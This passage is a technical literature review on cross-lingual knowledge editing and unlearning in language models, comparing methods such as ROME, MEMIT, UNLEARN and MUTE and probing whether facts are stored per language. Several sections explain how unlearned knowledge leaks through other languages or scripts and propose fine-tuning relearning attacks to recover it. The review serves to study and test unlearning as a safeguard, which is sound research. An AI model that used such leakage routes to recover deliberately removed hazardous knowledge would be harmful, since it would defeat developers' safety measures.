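An early example is *But is it really in Rome?* (Thibodeau, 2022), which used the editing method ROME, mostly on GPT-2. Thibodeau edited the model to say that cheese came from cow dung instead of cow's milk, but the edit did not change its answers about "fromage", the French word for cheese. He tentatively concluded that ROME mostly edits the associations of particular tokens, and that "cheese" and "fromage" would each need an edit.

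GPT-2 learned almost entirely from English text, so this experiment is a poor test of a multilingual model. The effects were also less tidy than they would be if each word had its own entry. Edits to one kind of cheese sometimes changed the answers about other kinds, and an edit to "cheddar" affected answers about "cheese" more than answers about "cheddar". Thibodeau warns that the results depended a lot on the prompt and that he would need many more tests.

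Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test between English and Chinese. They had GPT-4 translate 1,037 test questions, and human translators corrected about 6% of them. When they used ROME to make English edits to a version of LLaMA adapted to Chinese, the model's answers scored 94.6 out of 100 for overlap with the new answer on reworded English questions, but 26.7 on Chinese ones. Even 26.7 overstates the method's success, because partial overlap is easy to get. The edited model gave exactly the new answer only 6.8% of the time in Chinese, compared with 87.9% in English. Edits made in Chinese carried over to English about as badly.

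The same experiment also tested IKE, which serves as a control because it leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt, with examples of how to use it. When the fact was given in English, the model scored 93 on Chinese questions. The model could therefore understand the English fact and express it in Chinese, so the problem with ROME must lie in how it put the fact into the weights.

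Ifergan and colleagues edited 500 known facts in each language, mostly with MEMIT, and counted how often a successful edit produced the same false answer in other languages. In BLOOM, the most multilingual of their models, a fact known in one language was also known in a language with a different script 36% of the time, but edits carried over between scripts only 8.4% of the time. So for many facts the model knew in both languages, editing one language probably didn't change the answer in the other. Further training in Hebrew and English didn't increase transfer much. In a version of Mistral trained this way, 10% of Hebrew edits carried over to English and 6% of English edits carried over to Hebrew.

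Edits transferred much more often between languages that share a script, at a rate of 37.6% in the original Mistral. Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian shared more edits with each other than with languages in the Latin alphabet, even though the models' answers agreed more often across the two alphabets than within Cyrillic. Ifergan and colleagues take this mismatch as evidence that consistent answers can come from separate representations. They found similar patterns with ROME and ordinary fine-tuning.

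### Comparing the new answer with the old one

The problem persists in newer models. In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B in five languages. After English edits with AlphaEdit, Llama preferred the new answer to the old one in 97% of cases in English and 90% in German, but only 54% to 59% in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. The paper also cites the MLaKE and CLM-Bench benchmarks as showing the same drop between languages.

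A model that never knew the fact in Urdu would presumably prefer the new answer about half the time by luck, so those last figures don't mean that half the edits worked. The change from before to after the edit is more informative. The table gives the average change in the logarithm of the ratio of the new answer's probability to the old answer's, on CounterFact, a dataset of false facts.

| Edited in | Asked in English | In German | In Hindi | In Urdu | In Chinese |
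|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.86 | 4.63 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| The language of the question | 7.86 | 2.08 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 1.19 |

The edit typically multiplied the odds of the new answer relative to the old one by about 2,600 in English and by 1.3 in Hindi, even though Verma and colleagues had chosen the layers where English edits worked best in the other four languages.

The bottom row shows that edits made in Hindi, Urdu or Chinese were also weak, so English edits may have failed in those languages partly because the editing method works poorly there. Even so, an English edit had only about a third of the effect of a Hindi edit on Hindi answers, and about a seventh of the effect of a Chinese edit on Chinese answers. German is the exception, because English edits changed the German answers more than German edits did, so English and German seem to share many of their stored facts.

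Gemma gave very different results with the same method and dataset. English edits raised the score by 13.8 in English and by 6.1 to 12.6 in the other languages, often more than native edits did. On another dataset, zsRE, English edits failed even in English. The outcome probably depends heavily on how well the editor suits the model, since it seems unlikely that Gemma shares one dataset's facts across languages but stores the other's separately in each language.

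*Breaking Boundaries* (2024) also reports that updates often fail to spread to other languages, and points to scarce training data in languages such as Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. The editing methods ROME and MEMIT worked especially poorly in languages that build long words out of many parts. Either problem could make an edit fail in a language even if the model doesn't store facts separately for that language.

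### An editor trained on several languages

The most direct evidence that the editor matters came from Xu, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *Language Anisotropic Cross-Lingual Model Editing*. They worked with editors that learn from examples how to turn a requested change into a weight update. They first trained one such editor, MEND, only on English. Its edits succeeded in English, but their average accuracy across 53 languages was 24.8%. They then trained MEND on parallel sentences to make an edit requested in one language take effect in another. Average accuracy rose to 99.6%, although the edits were still requested only in English and concerned subjects that MEND had not seen in training.

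A request in English alone can change a fact in dozens of languages if the editor has learned what to change. The fact may still have been stored separately in each language, because the trained editor might have learned to alter several records at once. The test was also fairly easy. Xu and colleagues used an older kind of multilingual model that fills in missing words, and they expected the same string as the answer in every language, so the model never had to translate the new name. Unrelated answers stayed the same only 76% of the time, so the change may have been rather imprecise.

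Xu and colleagues then let the editor weight parts of its update differently for each language. The weights it learned were nearly the same across languages in most dimensions and differed only in small subsets, and accuracy for edits requested in any language rose only from 94.8% to 96.1%. If facts were stored mostly separately in each language, one might expect the editor to need larger differences. Other methods, such as MEMLA and LU-LAFNs (based on "language-agnostic factual neurons"), use external caches or masks on the model's weights to work around the poor transfer between languages.

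### A comparison using unlearning updates

Unlearning might spread differently from editing, because it only has to make the old answer less likely, whereas editing adds a new one. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) includes a small test with an unlearning update. Its method, CIR, removes directions that many texts share before changing any weights. To show why this is necessary, Sondej and Yang computed the update that unlearns "The capital of France is Paris" in Llama-3.2-1B and measured its cosine similarity to the updates for other sentences.

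The German version of the sentence matched at 54% and the Spanish at 48%, but the Russian at only 16% and the Portuguese at 4%. Sondej and Yang attribute the higher figures to similar words, since German "ist" and Spanish "es" resemble English "is". They conclude that a developer would have to make the model unlearn the fact in other languages too, and they cite Thibodeau's "fromage" as a similar case.

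This is weak evidence for separate records. It concerns one fact in a very small model, and Sondej and Yang compared weight updates without checking whether the model forgot the answer in each language. The English sentence "The capital of Spain is Madrid" matched at 84%, well above the German sentence about France. Several English sentences about chemistry matched at 7% to 10%, more than the Portuguese sentence about Paris. The measure evidently depends more on the form of a sentence than on the fact it states. The results do show that a plain unlearning update mostly acts on features of the wording, which would explain poor transfer between languages regardless of where the model stores its facts.

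### The reply that edits are narrow even in English

The failure in French may reflect a narrow edit rather than a separate French copy of the fact. ROME writes its change at the key that the subject's tokens produce, and Thibodeau found that the edit often fails in English when the prompt lacks those tokens. After he edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a prompt about a famous tower in Rome got a reply about the Colosseum. After he changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, the model still gave it as French when the prompt described her by one of her films. These failures in English do not show that the model stores one copy of a fact for names and another for descriptions.

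The effect of script fits this reply well. A name like "Bach" has the same spelling in English, French and Italian, so an edit keyed to its tokens reaches all three languages even if they share no concept of the composer. The Russian spelling uses different letters and therefore different tokens. Ifergan and colleagues themselves suspect that the way models split text into tokens explains much of the grouping by script.

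Verma and colleagues' measurements of $\alpha$ in Llama also support this view. At the layer where they applied ROME, $\alpha$ was 0.21 for German, 0.09 for Chinese, 0.03 for Hindi and 0.02 for Urdu. A Hindi question therefore received about 3% of the English update, so the edit barely acted on it, rather than overwriting the fact and then being overridden by a Hindi copy.

A model could still keep separate records of a fact. If two very different keys each retrieve "Paris" from the same matrix, the matrix contains two associations, and deleting one needn't affect the other. Thibodeau similarly suggests that what people see as one fact may be several facts for a transformer. On this view, a model may keep partly separate records not only for different languages but also for different names, descriptions and directions of a question. But the old answer could also come from a later layer that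 every language uses, with the edit only overriding it for English. Verma and colleagues warn that the layer where a method writes need not be the layer that stores the fact. Experiments that swap internal vectors between prompts address this more directly.

### Whether languages need different updates

Suppose the edit did reach the Hindi question in full. It might still be the wrong edit. Let $r_1$ be the vector that an English edit adds, and $r_2$ the vector that an edit made in Hindi would have added. Verma and colleagues split the shortfall into two parts:

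$$\frac{\lVert r_2 - \alpha r_1 \rVert^2}{\lVert r_1 \rVert^2} = (\gamma - \alpha)^2 + \frac{\lVert r_2^{\perp} \rVert^2}{\lVert r_1 \rVert^2}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the number that brings $\gamma r_1$ closest to $r_2$, and $r_2^{\perp}$ is the part of $r_2$ at right angles to $r_1$. Scaling the English update can fix the left-hand term but cannot supply the right-hand one. That right-hand term was large, with a length of about 0.9 relative to $r_1$. Picking the best layer separately for each of 82 facts only lowered it to between 0.77 and 0.80.

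*CLM-Bench* (2026) reports an even sharper separation between English and Chinese. The English and Chinese edits produced changes that were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.03 to 0.04, and involved largely different neurons. Editing in both languages together produced roughly the sum of the two separate changes. These results would be expected if each language had its own record of a fact. However, vectors in thousands of dimensions are often nearly at right angles, so these numbers mean little without a comparison between edits made with two wordings in the same language.

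Verma and colleagues made that comparison for 21 facts. The remainder was 0.72 when they only paraphrased the English prompt. It was 0.83 when they reversed the prompt from "The capital of X is Y" to "Y is the capital of X", the same as for a German translation. For Hindi, Urdu and Chinese, it ranged from 0.92 to 1.03. Most of the mismatch therefore appears within English, but the remainder for these three more distant languages was on average 0.25 higher than for a paraphrase (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.32).

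That extra mismatch could come from a separate record of the fact or from the language of the answer. The Hindi edit has to make the model write a Hindi word, and a vector that promotes Hindi tokens will differ from one that promotes English tokens even if the fact is shared. Verma and colleagues say that their results don't rule out shared representations.

They also tried making the keys more alike by training Llama to give the same fact similar internal vectors in different languages. For Hindi, $\alpha$ rose from 0.03 to 0.62, but the share of edits where the new answer beat the old one only rose from 49.6% to 50.2%. That share rose 12.5 points for Urdu and 6 for Chinese, and fell 11 for German. If mismatched keys were the whole problem, the gains should have been larger and more consistent. But this test used ROME, which scored only 51% in English on the same dataset before the extra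 training, so there was little success in English to transfer to other languages.

### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would hold back some English wordings as well as the translations. Researchers would pick facts that the model gives correctly in both English and Russian, then edit or unlearn each one in English, leaving out a nickname, a description without the name, and a reversed question. They could then compare how often the model still gives the old answer to the held-back English wordings and in Russian. Testing one language in two scripts, such as Hindi in its own script and in Latin letters, would help separate the effect of spelling from that of language.

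If the old answer survives about equally often with the held-back English wordings and with Russian, a narrow edit explains the results without a separate Russian record. If Russian still recovers the answer but none of the held-back English wordings do, narrowness within English can't be the reason. A block that only English text triggers could still explain the difference, so the researchers would also need to check whether the English fact is really gone, which they could do by running Deeb and Roger's fine-tuning attack only in English.

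If a fact stays lost in English after a strong attack while the model still answers in Russian, that would be good evidence for a separate record. If the fact returns in English, the result would be harder to interpret, because the weights may have held it in blocked form all along, or the fine-tuning may have given English questions a new way to reach the Russian record. An easy first step would be to use an editor that works well in English and check which answers survive in paraphrases, reversed questions and translations, all of which Verma and colleagues' comparison of 21 facts already includes.

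## The view that forgetting spreads if it is aimed at the right part of the model

Most unlearning methods were not designed for several languages. Gradient ascent, DPO and NPO make the correct answers to a few questions in one language less likely, through whatever change to the weights does this fastest. Xiang and colleagues found that the effect appears mostly in the late layers. The third explanation is that leakage is a fault of such methods, and that changing the parts of the model that the languages share should make it forget the fact in all of them.

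### Early tests in other languages

In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) took the model that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter and prompted it in Spanish and Russian. GPT-4 scored the completions for familiarity with the books. The model scored 77% lower than the original Llama-2 in English, and it also scored lower in Spanish and Russian, which Lynch and colleagues took as a sign of "meaningful cross-lingual generalization". But Llama-2 scored much lower in both of those languages than in English, so it had less knowledge to lose in them.

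Their other tests show that the knowledge was still in the model. The familiarity score rises when a model uses terms specific to the series, which Eldan and Russinovich had trained this model to avoid. The altered model did about as well as Llama-2 on trivia questions and slightly better on short-answer questions. Linear probes read the answers to easy questions from its hidden vectors as accurately as from Llama-2's. So forgetting can spread to other languages without removing the knowledge, and a method that passes a test in Spanish could have only suppressed the fact.

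Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, tested unlearning on 100 real but little-known people from Wikipedia. Their method extends Eldan and Russinovich's name swap. They asked the original model about 20 other people in place of the target, averaged its predictions and put the target's name back, then trained the model to match the result. They compared this with seven other methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, and report that most of the methods still worked when the questions were in another language or used an alias.

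These facts came from pretraining, so the result isn't limited to facts a model was just taught. However, Llama-2 may have read about such obscure people almost entirely in English. The models might also have learned only to react to a name, although the aliases are some evidence against this.

### How UNLEARN subtracts a subspace

Lizzo and Heck (2024), in *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models*, try to find the directions in the weights that carry some piece of knowledge and subtract them. Their method, UNLEARN, has four steps:

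1. Replace the model's weights with random ones and train the layers one at a time on the material to be forgotten, keeping the others frozen. Each trained matrix $T$ is the product of two thin matrices, so it can use only a few directions (16 in their experiments). These directions are the task subspace.
2. Do the same for related material that the model should keep, which gives a second matrix $T_o$.
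3. Take the main directions $u_k$ of $T$, its singular vectors, and remove whatever they have in common with the main directions $v_j$ of $T_o$:

$$u_k' = u_k - \sum_j \frac{u_k \cdot v_j}{v_j \cdot v_j}\, v_j$$

4. Rebuild a matrix $T'$ from the corrected directions and subtract it from the original pretrained weights, so that $W' = W - T'$.

The third step makes the method selective. Without it, when Lizzo and Heck removed Llama 2 70B's ability to solve maths word problems, the model's score on those problems fell from 48% to 2%, but its score on plain arithmetic also fell, from 99% to 63%. With the third step, it scored 9% on word problems and 96% on arithmetic.

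It isn't obvious why subtracting $T'$ should work, because two networks can do the same job with their weights arranged quite differently. A matrix trained from random weights may therefore not line up with the pretrained weights, so the case for UNLEARN depends on its results.

### UNLEARN and its rivals across languages

Lizzo and Heck (2026) tested the method across languages in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*. They translated TOFU into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, and also wrote the Hindi and Chinese versions in Latin letters. They had models unlearn 20 authors in one language, then tested the models in the other languages. They counted forgetting as successful when forget quality, the p-value from TOFU's comparison with a retain-only model, was above 0.1. Utility combines nine measures of what the model should still be able to do.

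The table shows Llama 3 after unlearning in English. KL minimisation penalises drift from the original model on the retain set, and FLAT adjusts the loss using only the forget set.

| Method | Forget quality in English | Utility in English | Forget quality in Spanish | Utility in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.62 | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.59 |
| Gradient ascent | 1 × 10⁻²³ | 0.00 | 8 × 10⁻²² | 0.00 |
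| KL minimisation | 4 × 10⁻³² | 0.00 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.05 |
| Gradient difference | 3 × 10⁻²⁵ | 0.59 | 4 × 10⁻²² | 0.05 |
| DPO | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.54 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.05 |
| NPO | 0.03 | 0.23 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.09 |
| FLAT | 0.08 | 0.61 | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.42 |
| UNLEARN | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.51 |

UNLEARN is the only method that passes in either language. The other six failed in English, so we can't tell from their Spanish results whether successful forgetting spreads. Lizzo and Heck also tested smaller forget sets in English, where NPO passed with 0.79 for two authors and 0.63 for ten. Testing that ten-author model in Spanish would have been a fairer comparison.

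A very low forget quality also shows only that a model's answers differ greatly from a retain-only model's, which can happen because gradient ascent has wrecked the model, even if it no longer gives the facts. Most of the rival methods seem to have damaged the model in Spanish too, since utility collapsed there even though the training was only in English. By contrast, Xiang and colleagues' Turkish-taught model kept nearly all the Turkish knowledge it was meant to keep after DPO in English. They removed only two authors, so the size of the forget set could explain the difference, as could the training settings.

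UNLEARN's results depend on script. In Llama 3, forgetting in English carried over to Spanish, Italian and Hindi in Latin letters (forget quality p = 0.17), but not to Hindi in its own script (0.04). Aya 23, a multilingual model, showed the same split for Chinese, with 0.15 in Latin letters and 0.05 in characters. The language and the facts were the same in each pair, so at least part of the leak came from the script. The gaps are modest, though, because the p-values fall close to either side of an arbitrary threshold. Llama 3's utility in native-script Hindi also fell from 0.41 to 0.28, so general damage may have lowered its forget quality in that script.

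The failure is much clearer in the opposite direction. When Llama 3 unlearned the authors in native-script Hindi, forget quality was 0.002 in English and about 0.000001 in Italian. When it unlearned them in Hindi written in Latin letters, forget quality in English was 0.11, just enough to pass.

How far forgetting spreads also depends on the model. In Mistral 7B, which Lizzo and Heck class as English-only, UNLEARN reached 0.32 in English and less than one in a million in Spanish. They suggest that a model without real proficiency in Spanish overfits to the facts it learns in that language, which is close to saying that it stores a separate Spanish record. In Llama 4, forgetting spread better from English to native-script Hindi than it had in Llama 3, but still fell short at 0.08. The third explanation may therefore hold only for models proficient in both languages, and the second for weaker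 ones.

### Removing the shared part or one language's part

Lizzo and Heck then used UNLEARN to divide the stored facts into a part shared across languages and a part specific to each one. They computed a subspace for each language and took the overlap as the shared part. After they removed the shared part, the models passed the forgetting test in every language and stayed useful. The models forgot the facts in only one language when just that language's specific part was removed.

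This result counts against the strongest version of the second explanation, because a model that kept a complete Hindi copy of each fact outside the shared part should still have answered in Hindi after losing the shared part. The result also suggests why facts can still be recovered in other languages after ordinary unlearning. Removing the English remainder is enough to stop the English answers, so a method trained only on English could remove just that and leave the shared part intact.

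The remainder could hold part of the fact, or it could hold what the model needs to express the fact in one language. If it only helps with expression, removing it suppresses the fact, as in the first explanation.

Finding the overlap also takes data in all the languages. The experiment therefore shows that the languages share something a developer can remove, but not that a developer could find it from English alone. The results for unlearning in a single language are better evidence on that point, and in those tests the model still leaked the knowledge in native-script Hindi and Chinese.

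### How MUTE chooses a layer

In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) target a layer instead of a subspace. Their method, MUTE (Multilingual Unlearning via Targeted Erasure), applies an existing unlearning method to one selected middle layer and freezes the rest. They reason that early layers handle the surface form of each language, while a change in the middle should reach the concept space that languages share.

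They use two scores to find such a layer. The first, centred kernel alignment (CKA), checks whether two languages arrange the same questions in the same way. For each language $a$, they feed in a set of questions, collect the last-token vectors as the rows of a matrix $H_a$, and compute $K_a = H_a H_a^\top$, a table of how similar each question is to every other. They then compare the tables for two languages:

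$$\text{CKA}(a,b) = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K_a, K_b)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K_a, K_a)\,\text{HSIC}(K_b, K_b)}}$$

HSIC measures how closely two tables agree. The score is near 1 if questions that are close together in English are also close together in German. MUTE averages this score over all pairs of languages at each layer.

The other score, the Linguistic Regions Development Score (LRDS), measures how much the vectors cluster by language. For pairs of texts with different meanings, it is the average similarity of same-language pairs minus the average similarity of different-language pairs. A score near zero means that the vectors of two unrelated texts are hardly any more similar when the texts share a language.

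A layer qualifies if its CKA is at least the average across layers and its LRDS is at most $\alpha$ times the lowest value in the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, layers 8 to 23 of the 32 qualify. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu set $\alpha$ separately for each model, between 1.5 and 4.4, and recommend choosing it by looking at the curves, so the selection of layers depends partly on judgement.

Which of these layers they use depends on the unlearning method. For RMU and SimNPO, they use the earliest layer where alignment peaks (layer 9 in Llama), so that the damage carries through every later layer and none of them can rebuild the concept. For SLUG, which takes a single large gradient step, their formula gives the deepest qualifying layer, layer 23, but they used layer 20.

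### What MUTE gains in languages it never trained on

Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu used high-school chemistry to stand in for hazardous knowledge, and history and law to stand in for the knowledge to keep. They first fine-tuned Llama on exam questions from all these subjects in seven languages. They then ran RMU on 203 chemistry questions in English, Spanish and Portuguese, changing one layer at a time. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, in German, French, Hindi and Italian, the four languages they left out of the unlearning.

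| Layer changed | Chemistry | History and law |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 51.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 31.8 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 46.8 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 49.8 |
| 30 | 71.5 | 51.5 |

Unlearning at layers 9 and 16 removed the chemistry answers in all four languages and left most of the history and law intact. At layer 2, it erased nearly everything in the languages outside the unlearning data, and at layer 30 it had little effect, even in English. Training on German, French and Italian instead gave almost the same result, with English, Spanish and Portuguese now among the languages left out of the data.

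The model had learned the questions in every language, so it could have stored the answers separately for each one. It still stopped answering in German, without any German unlearning data, and in Hindi, which uses a different script. Ordinary unlearning methods have seldom achieved this without badly damaging the model.

MUTE was compared with gradient ascent on all layers, using the same three languages. The more aggressive version of gradient ascent lowered the chemistry score to 1% on average, but left only 20% on history and law, against 55% for MUTE. A gentler version kept 62% on history and law but left chemistry at 56%. MUTE clearly did better, but this comparison changes the training objective as well as the layer, and gradient ascent is known for ruining models. Running RMU or SimNPO on all layers would show how much of the gain comes from choosing the layer.

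### Whether the selection rule finds the right layer

Other results from the same experiments cast doubt on the rule. With SimNPO in Llama, a change near the bottom of the model left chemistry at 0.7% and history and law at 55%, nearly as good as the 0% and 59% at layer 9. The collapse at layer 2 may therefore be mostly a problem with RMU. With SLUG, a change at layer 9 erased everything, including history and law, and a change at layer 20 left chemistry at 35%.

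The rule did worse on Qwen-2.5-7B, where it selected layers 19 to 24. After unlearning at layer 19, which Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu chose, the model still answered 16% of the chemistry questions on average across 12 languages. After unlearning at layer 12, outside the selected range, it answered under 2%, and its score on history and law was only about 1.5 points lower than at layer 19. At layer 23, inside the range, it still answered 34% of the chemistry questions.

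BLOOM, the third model, adds little evidence. Unlearning at the chosen layer reduced its chemistry score to zero, but BLOOM had answered only 17% of the English questions correctly before unlearning, less than the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

A change in the middle of a model can spread forgetting much further than one near the end, but it's less clear that similarity between languages identifies the best place. MUTE's results can't be ranked against UNLEARN's because the facts, languages and scores differ. In *Thesis Proposal*, Bronec and Helcl describe research on cross-lingual unlearning as fragmented and plan to extend existing English benchmarks with parallel translations.

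### Whether the knowledge is gone

Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu claim that MUTE removes the knowledge, and their evidence is a test called the logit lens. It takes the hidden vector at a middle layer and converts it into word probabilities as if that layer were the last:

$$P_{\text{lens}}(y \mid x, l) = \text{softmax}\big(E \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_l)\big)_y$$

Here $h_l$ is the vector at layer $l$ and $E$ is the model's matrix of word vectors. If unlearning only blocked the output, the correct answer might still show up partway through the model. After RMU at layer 9, the lens gave the correct English chemistry answer a probability of 1.5%, down from 29.4% before unlearning. After the failed attempt at layer 30, the probability was still 29.4%.

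That drop is too large to be the loss of what the model had learned. Before the fine-tuning on these questions, when Llama got only 12% of them right in English, the lens already gave the correct answer 23.0%. Teaching raised accuracy to 86% but the lens reading by only about six points, so the lens barely registers the knowledge in question. If the model before fine-tuning serves as a rough stand-in for a retain-only model, residual access on this measure is:

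$$R = \frac{1.5 - 23.0}{29.4 - 23.0} \approx -3.4$$

The unlearned model's accuracy of 0% to 2% is suspicious, because a model that didn't know the answers but still chose among four options would get about a quarter right. The unlearned model has probably stopped producing answer choices for chemistry questions at all, as one would expect when RMU scrambles the vectors for a whole subject. A block on the subject of chemistry would also spread to German and Hindi if it were placed where the languages share a representation.

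Even when the lens finds no trace of an answer, the knowledge may only be suppressed. The lens reads vectors in one fixed way, and Reisizadeh and colleagues' trained decoder recovered answers after RMU where simpler probes had suggested that unlearning had succeeded. The lens also reads only what the model computes for a given question, while the weights may hold more. In MUTE's case they almost certainly do, because the fine-tuning that taught the chemistry answers changed weights in every layer, and MUTE then altered only layer 9. The other 31 layers still have their fine-tuned weights, and putting back layer 9's weights from before MUTE would restore the model exactly. An outsider wouldn't have those weights, but a little fine-tuning might repair the layer well enough.

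Relearning and steering would test this directly, but the evidence for MUTE and UNLEARN includes neither. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu evaluated MUTE by accuracy and the logit lens, while Lizzo and Heck judged UNLEARN by forget quality and utility. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026), they later reinterpreted their results as evidence that a model can pass a forgetting test while the information remains accessible. They left relearning and other deliberate attacks to future work.

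Deeb and Roger's attack would be a good first test of whether these methods remove knowledge or only suppress it. For UNLEARN, researchers could fine-tune the unlearned model on some of the forgotten authors, in English only, and then ask about the others in English and Spanish. For MUTE, they could fine-tune on four-fifths of the chemistry questions and test the rest in English and German. As a control, they would need to give the same fine-tuning to a model that had learned only the history and law questions, because practice on chemistry questions teaches any model something about answering them. If the unlearned model then did clearly better than the control on the remaining questions, MUTE would have suppressed the answers in every language rather than removed them. If it did no better, that result would be much stronger evidence of removal than the logit lens can provide.

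## Where multilingual models hold a fact

Suppose someone asks a model in German for the capital of France. The first explanation requires the German question to reach the same stored fact as the English one. The second requires a partly separate German record, and the third requires a shared stage that a developer can find and change. Researchers have looked for shared stages in models that have not unlearned anything. They have good evidence that models represent meanings in a form shared across languages, but much less evidence about where models store the answers.

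### Reading the middle layers as words

The logit lens, which Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu used to check MUTE, shows which words a model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used the lens on Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. They picked 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so they could read both probabilities directly. In one task, the model translated French, German or Russian words into Chinese, and in another it filled in the missing word of a Chinese sentence.

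In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English translation had any noticeable probability. The probability of the English word then rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. In the largest version, with 80 layers, English dominated from layer 41 to layer 70 and Chinese after that.

Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's middle layers work in a concept space that is closer to English than to other languages, rather than translating everything into English first. They also measured how far the hidden vectors pointed in directions that affect the scores for the next token. Until layer 70, this figure was only about 20% of the value for a typical output token, so most of the vector held something other than a word.

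The preference for English seems to come from the training data. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that Baichuan-2, a mainly Chinese model, favoured Chinese words in its middle layers even when the input was English. BLOOM, whose training data was more balanced, favoured no particular language.

The lens detects only the part of a vector that would affect the next word immediately. The rest of the vector could hold an answer that a later layer uses, which is another reason to distrust the lens as a test of removal.

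### Swapping the concept and the language

Activation patching can show whether a model uses what its vectors contain. Researchers run two prompts, copy a vector from the first run into the second, and see how the answer changes. Meng and colleagues used a similar method, in which they corrupted the subject of a prompt and then restored the original vectors.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, asked Llama 2 7B to translate "book" from German to Italian in one prompt, and "lemon" from French to Chinese in another. They then copied the last token's vector from the "book" prompt into the "lemon" prompt, one layer at a time. When they copied it at layers 0 to 11, the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese. At layers 12 to 16 it answered "lemon" in Italian, and at later layers "book" in Italian. The vector therefore contained the output language before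 it contained the word to translate.

This result doesn't settle whether the model has one concept of a book or a slightly different one for each language. If there is one concept, the vector for a word might be roughly the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_\ell$. Averaging the vectors for "book" over $k$ languages would then leave the concept intact:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

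Dumas and colleagues averaged a model's vectors for "book" across German, Dutch, Chinese, Russian and Spanish, and put the result in place of "lemon". The model translated it into the Chinese word for "book", with a higher probability than when they used a vector from one language. Averaging over different prompts in the same language brought no such gain. Averaging across languages also helped in other models, including Aya 23. This suggests that the languages share a concept, because if each had its own, the model shouldn't be able to translate the average.

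This is strong evidence that the models can use a representation shared by several languages. But the evidence comes from simple words such as "book", which a model can translate without any knowledge of the world beyond vocabulary.

### Shared features in a larger model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of it in which 30 million "features", many tied to a recognisable concept, replace the neurons of the feed-forward modules. They traced which features led to an answer, then checked the tracing by changing those features in the real model.

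Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages it used similar features for "small" and for the idea of an opposite, while other features tracked the language. The researchers could change each of these separately. When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. Replacing the "small" features with "hot" features made it give the opposite of "hot" in each language, and changing the language features changed the language of the answer.

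The overlap was large but incomplete. Of the 27 features in the groups labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams. The features for "large" had stronger direct links to English words than to French or Chinese ones, so English was still the default output.

To test how general the sharing was, Lindsey and colleagues compared which features became active on paragraphs and their translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and it was greater in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. If larger models do share more features across languages, an unlearning update that reaches those features should spread further in them. Blocking only English output should also leave more shared features available in other languages. However, the comparison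 covers only two models, and the researchers say their method satisfactorily explains only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Which steps of recalling a fact are shared

In the most relevant experiments, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues tested XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5 on Wikidata facts in English and ten other languages (*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, 2024). Earlier work on English models had divided recall into three steps: the model adds stored information about the subject to the subject's vector, passes information about the subject and the relation to the last token, and then extracts the answer.

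To see which steps depend on the language, they copied the last token's vector from an English prompt into another prompt that differed in language, subject or relation. The table uses their own example sentences to illustrate the findings.

| English prompt that supplied the vector | Prompt that received it | Answer at some middle layers | What the vector contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is" | "The language spoken in Germany is" | Berlin | The relation "capital of" |
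| "France's capital is" | "El idioma oficial de Francia es" (Spanish: "The official language of France is") | París, in Spanish | The relation, but not yet the output language |
| "France's capital is" | "La capital de Alemania es" (Spanish: "The capital of Germany is") | Berlin, in English | The relation and the output language |

In XGLM and EuroLLM, the relation reached the last token before the language did, and the answer came after both. In mT5, the relation and the language arrived at about the same time. Dumas and colleagues found that the language came first, but they used translation, where the output language is part of the task.

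In the last row, an instruction formed from an English sentence extracts an answer from a Spanish mention of Germany. Fierro and colleagues conclude that subject and relation representations are largely independent of language, but extraction is specific to each language.

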